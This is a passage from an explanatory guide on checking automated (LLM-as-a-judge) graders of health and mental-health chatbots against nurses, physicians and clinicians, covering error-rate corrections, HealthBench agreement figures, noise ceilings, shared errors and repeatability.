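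| Absolute score: "A scores at least 3.5" | The nurses' scores match experts' scores on anchor conversations; absolute agreement is high | The interval includes differences in severity, and all of it lies above 3.5 | A ranking that stays the same with other nurses |
| Safety rate: "Fewer than 1% of A's conversations contain dangerous advice" | Scenarios reflect real use; second nurses check every flagged conversation and a large random sample of the rest | The estimate allows for missed dangers and false alarms; the upper end of the interval is below 1%, including under the second nurses' labels | High raw agreement, or no failures in a small study |

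## Using human grades to check automated graders

Suppose the insurer wants 10,000 conversations graded, far more than its nurses can read. The nurses and an automated grader each score the same 300. If their scores are close enough, the automated grader scores the other 9,700 alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the typical arrangement.

Researchers can also use the small sample to correct the automated grader's results, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. They work out its sensitivity (the share of dangerous conversations it flags) and its specificity (the share of safe ones it passes), and then calculate:

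*corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

This treats the nurses' grades as correct. Suppose 6% of the conversations are dangerous, but the nurses pass half of those because of their trainer's mistaken ruling on "see your doctor". The automated grader correctly flags the full 6%. Measured against the nurses' grades, though, it seems to have wrongly flagged 3 of every 97 safe conversations, a specificity of 96.9%. The formula then lowers the correct 6% to 3%, and the insurer would publish half the true rate for all 10,000 conversations.

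*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that a sample like this measures the automated grader's agreement with people, not its correctness. If the insurer knew how often its nurses were wrong, it could correct for that too, but this correction assumes the nurses and the automated grader make mistakes independently.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, uses this arrangement on a large scale. The chatbot being tested writes the next reply in each of 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, who wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, a reply might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned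 divided by the most a reply could earn.

To check GPT-4.1, OpenAI compared it with physicians on 34 "consensus criteria", which apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the 60,896 grades that 186 of the physicians gave. Each grade records whether one reply met one criterion. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so an automated grader that always said "met" would agree with 77% of their grades. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, which gives failures as much weight as passes:

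*F1 for "met" = 2 × both said "met" ÷ (2 × both said "met" + disagreements)*

*macro-F1 = average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met"*

GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, while a grader that always returned "met" would score 0.44. OpenAI also found that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians and physicians' agreement with one another both ranged from 55% to 75%.

Others have repeated the comparison with mixed results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.681 between physicians, on a random sample of 3,000 of the physicians' examples. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, automated graders working in English reached 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the original conversations, below the 0.728 between physicians. So whether an automated grader agrees with physicians as well as they agree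 with each other depends partly on the grader and the conversations.

Matching the physicians is also a modest achievement. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, so most disagreements have no majority to show who was right. The published figures imply that when one physician failed a reply on a criterion, a second agreed only about half the time. An automated grader that finds failures as well as a physician does could still miss many of them.

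Some of that disagreement comes from the test itself. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information they needed, compared with 13% of cases with no uncertainty and 13% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. Fuller scenarios might make both physicians and automated graders more consistent, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that ambiguous or missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

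Similar agreement with physicians doesn't guarantee similar results either. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, uses GPT-4o mini as its grader. Its developers had tested three automated graders against the physicians' grades and found no significant difference. In a rerun on 250 conversations, three chatbots had error rates of 19% to 22% on the consensus criteria, compared with 8% to 12% in OpenAI's paper. The smaller sample and a newer version of one chatbot may explain part of the gap, but a buyer with a limit of 15% would have rejected all three chatbots based on the rerun and accepted them based on the paper.

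### How good is "as good as a human"?

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for their automated grader in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with simulated users, who had problems such as depression or psychosis and tried to draw out harmful replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every turn from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful).

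To check these scores, 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States gave 488 ratings of 375 turns. They didn't know which chatbot had written a reply or what score the automated grader had given it. Two doctors' ratings of the same turn correlated at 0.41, with an intraclass correlation of 0.31. A doctor's ratings correlated with the automated grader's at 0.49. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings were "at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment".

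Clinicians' noise lowers both correlations, but not equally. Suppose each rating is the sum of a view that clinicians share and noise particular to one clinician. If endlessly many clinicians rated a turn, their noise would average out and leave only the shared view. The correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians includes noise from both of them. A correlation between one clinician and this ideal average includes noise from only one, and so equals the square root:

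*highest possible correlation with one clinician = √0.41 = 0.64*

This limit is called the noise ceiling. Even a perfect automated grader, whose scores always matched the ideal average, would have a correlation of only 0.64 with a single clinician's ratings. Dividing the observed figure by the ceiling estimates how well the actual grader matches the ideal average:

*0.49 ÷ 0.64 = 0.77*

The same arithmetic gives figures for one clinician and for the average of two:

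| Source of the scores | Correlation with another clinician | Correlation with the ideal average |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Average of two clinicians | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Automated grader | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Perfect grader | 0.64 | 1.00 |

On these figures, the automated grader was better than one clinician and about as good as two. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) is therefore wrong to assume that an automated grader can't be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. But "as good as a human" is a low standard when human grades are this noisy. With a correlation of 0.77, about 40% of the variation in the automated scores is unrelated to the clinicians' shared view.

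The square-root rule worked well in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of second-language speaking tests with 80 trained raters. The rule predicted a correlation of 0.60 between one rater's fluency scores and the panel's average, and the measured correlation was 0.62. The study also warns against reading a noise-corrected figure as a human score. In the audit, the human figure is 0.64, and 0.77 is an estimate of how well the automated grader would do against an average that nobody has collected.

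That estimate is imprecise because only 104 turns had ratings from at least two clinicians. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.41 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.56, which includes 0.49, and the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 0.66 to 1. The audit also included similar numbers of turns from each of the automated grader's ten score levels. This gives plenty of harmful replies, but it probably makes the correlation higher than it would be in a random sample, where more of the scores might be close together.

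### Errors that people and machines share

The noise ceiling treats whatever clinicians agree on as correct. In the audit, the clinicians and the automated grader both saw each exchange without the earlier conversation. Both would therefore miss contradictions between replies, and correcting for noise would not reveal them.

In a separate check, a psychiatrist scored a third of the conversations, each as a whole, and his scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 with the automated grader's. But he was a lead author who had helped write the simulated users' instructions and select the mental-health criteria, so both sets of scores may reflect the same assumptions, ones that another psychiatrist would question.

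A very reliable panel may still be measuring the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one automated grader with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The grader's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowd workers. Random noise can't explain the gap, because the crowd workers agreed well with one another. For coherence, the reliability of the panel average was 0.83 for the crowd workers and 0.79 for the experts. Correcting for noise raises the grader's correlation on coherence from 0.57 to 0.64 with the experts but leaves it at 0.03 with the crowd workers.

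The experts' average was no better at predicting the crowd workers' ratings. Differences between the summarising systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowd workers', no more than chance would produce. The crowd workers' ratings depended more on which article the summary was about. Their ratings would therefore have been almost useless for ranking the systems, however well the workers agreed. Narayanan could not identify why the panels differed, and the experts had seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones.

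A second automated grader is a weak check on the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several automated graders on essays, chatbot replies and whole conversations that people had already graded. When Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, was confidently wrong, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the mistakes had been independent.

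On whole conversations, the automated graders' agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.61 with one another and 0.35 with the human labels. Noise in the labels may explain part of that gap, since agreement between one person and the others was only 0.29. Still, automated graders can agree with one another more than they agree with people, so the correlation of 0.91 between two companies' models in the mental-health audit is poor evidence that either was right.

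### Criteria on which people disagree

Using the noise ceiling also means assuming that graders disagree at random. If they disagree because they apply different standards, as the psychiatrists did in Jafari and colleagues' study, an automated grader could match their average grade perfectly without reflecting any one grader's standards.

Even when disagreement is random, comparing the automated grader with a panel's average can make it look better than it is. If three clinicians had rated every turn in the audit, the automated grader's correlation with their average would be about 0.63. The correlation between two clinicians is only 0.41, but part of that gap comes from averaging the panel's ratings. A fairer test compares the automated grader and a single clinician with the same reference, such as the average of two other clinicians. The automated grader's correlation would then be 0.58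 and the clinician's 0.49.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this problem in studies of automated graders for computer code. Where people disagreed, comparing automated graders with combined human labels often made the graders appear to match or surpass humans. The same effect may partly explain why VERA-MH's automated grader agreed more with the clinicians' consensus (alpha of 0.81) than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.77).

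*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer human standard, comparing each of three physicians with the answer the other two agreed on. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides. The automated grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval includes their average. The second option is too generous because the interval widens when physicians grade fewer answers, which makes passing easier.

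Automated graders can also do better on some criteria than on others. Badawi and colleagues compared four automated graders with clinical experts and found them reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety and relevance. The automated graders also gave higher scores than the experts. The insurer could reasonably use such a grader to check whether replies contain enough information, but have the nurses grade safety.

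### Chatbots outside the sample

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction to an automated grader's results may not work equally well for all the models in a comparison. Suppose 10% of conversations are dangerous with both A and B, and the automated grader never flags a safe one. It catches 90% of A's dangerous conversations but only 60% of B's, because B's calm, detailed style makes its mistakes less obvious. It therefore flags 9% of A's conversations and 6% of B's. If the nurses checked only A's conversations, the insurer would divide both rates by 0.9 and get 10% for A and 6.7% for B. B would look safer only because the automated grader missed more of its dangerous conversations.

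Some automated graders also favour their own replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models score conversations that included their own, and on average a model rated its own replies 0.9 points less concerning than the other three did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored individual turns, was also one of the nine chatbots tested, although the paper reports that its main graders were not. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored whole conversations, was not among the nine. Sonnet 4.5 had the best whole-conversation safety scores and kept its lead when an OpenAI model played the user and did the scoring, though its average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9.

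Researchers often use an automated grader on material it wasn't checked on. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to apply more than 41,000 HealthBench criteria to the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. GPT-4.1 found harmful content in 22.2% of the summaries for which physicians had anticipated a specific harmful claim. The researchers had no clinical expertise and relied on the physicians' earlier grades of chatbot replies to show that GPT-4.1 was accurate. Those grades covered only the 34 consensus criteria. GPT-4.1 may be just as accurate on Google's summaries, but a few hundred new grades from physicians would have tested that.

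The insurer should therefore have its nurses grade conversations from every chatbot it compares, and grade a new sample whenever a chatbot or the automated grader changes. Two nurses should each grade some of those conversations, because the insurer can't estimate the noise ceiling from single grades.

### Repeatability and accuracy

Repeatability is how closely an automated grader's scores match when it scores the same conversation again. It is easy to measure because it requires no human graders, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. An automated grader that gave every conversation a 4 would be perfectly repeatable, even though its scores wouldn't distinguish good conversations from bad ones.

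Tiwari (2026) measured both in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Nine people scored 300 short answers from GPT-2, an early language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two small models that run on an ordinary computer scored each answer three times with the same rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
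| Average error compared with people | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

The model with more repeatable scores was less accurate. Noise in the human scores can't explain the low correlations, because two people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967. With nine people, the noise ceiling is above 0.99, and correcting for it barely changes either correlation. People rarely agree this closely on marks out of 100. They may have done so here because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly wrong.

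Both models are small and old, so these correlations shouldn't be used to judge current automated graders. But newer graders can also be far more repeatable than accurate. In the mental-health audit, rewording the rubric barely changed the automated scores for whole conversations, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96. The automated scores for single turns had an estimated correlation of only 0.77 with the clinicians' ideal average.

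An automated grader that gives repeatable scores can also be more accurate on some subjects than others. The correlation between LLaMA-3-8B's scores and people's was 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics, though each figure comes from only 60 answers. If the insurer's automated grader were similarly weak at dose calculations, running it three times on the conversation with the man who had flu would probably give the same wrong score each time. The insurer would learn more by asking a nurse to check the arithmetic.
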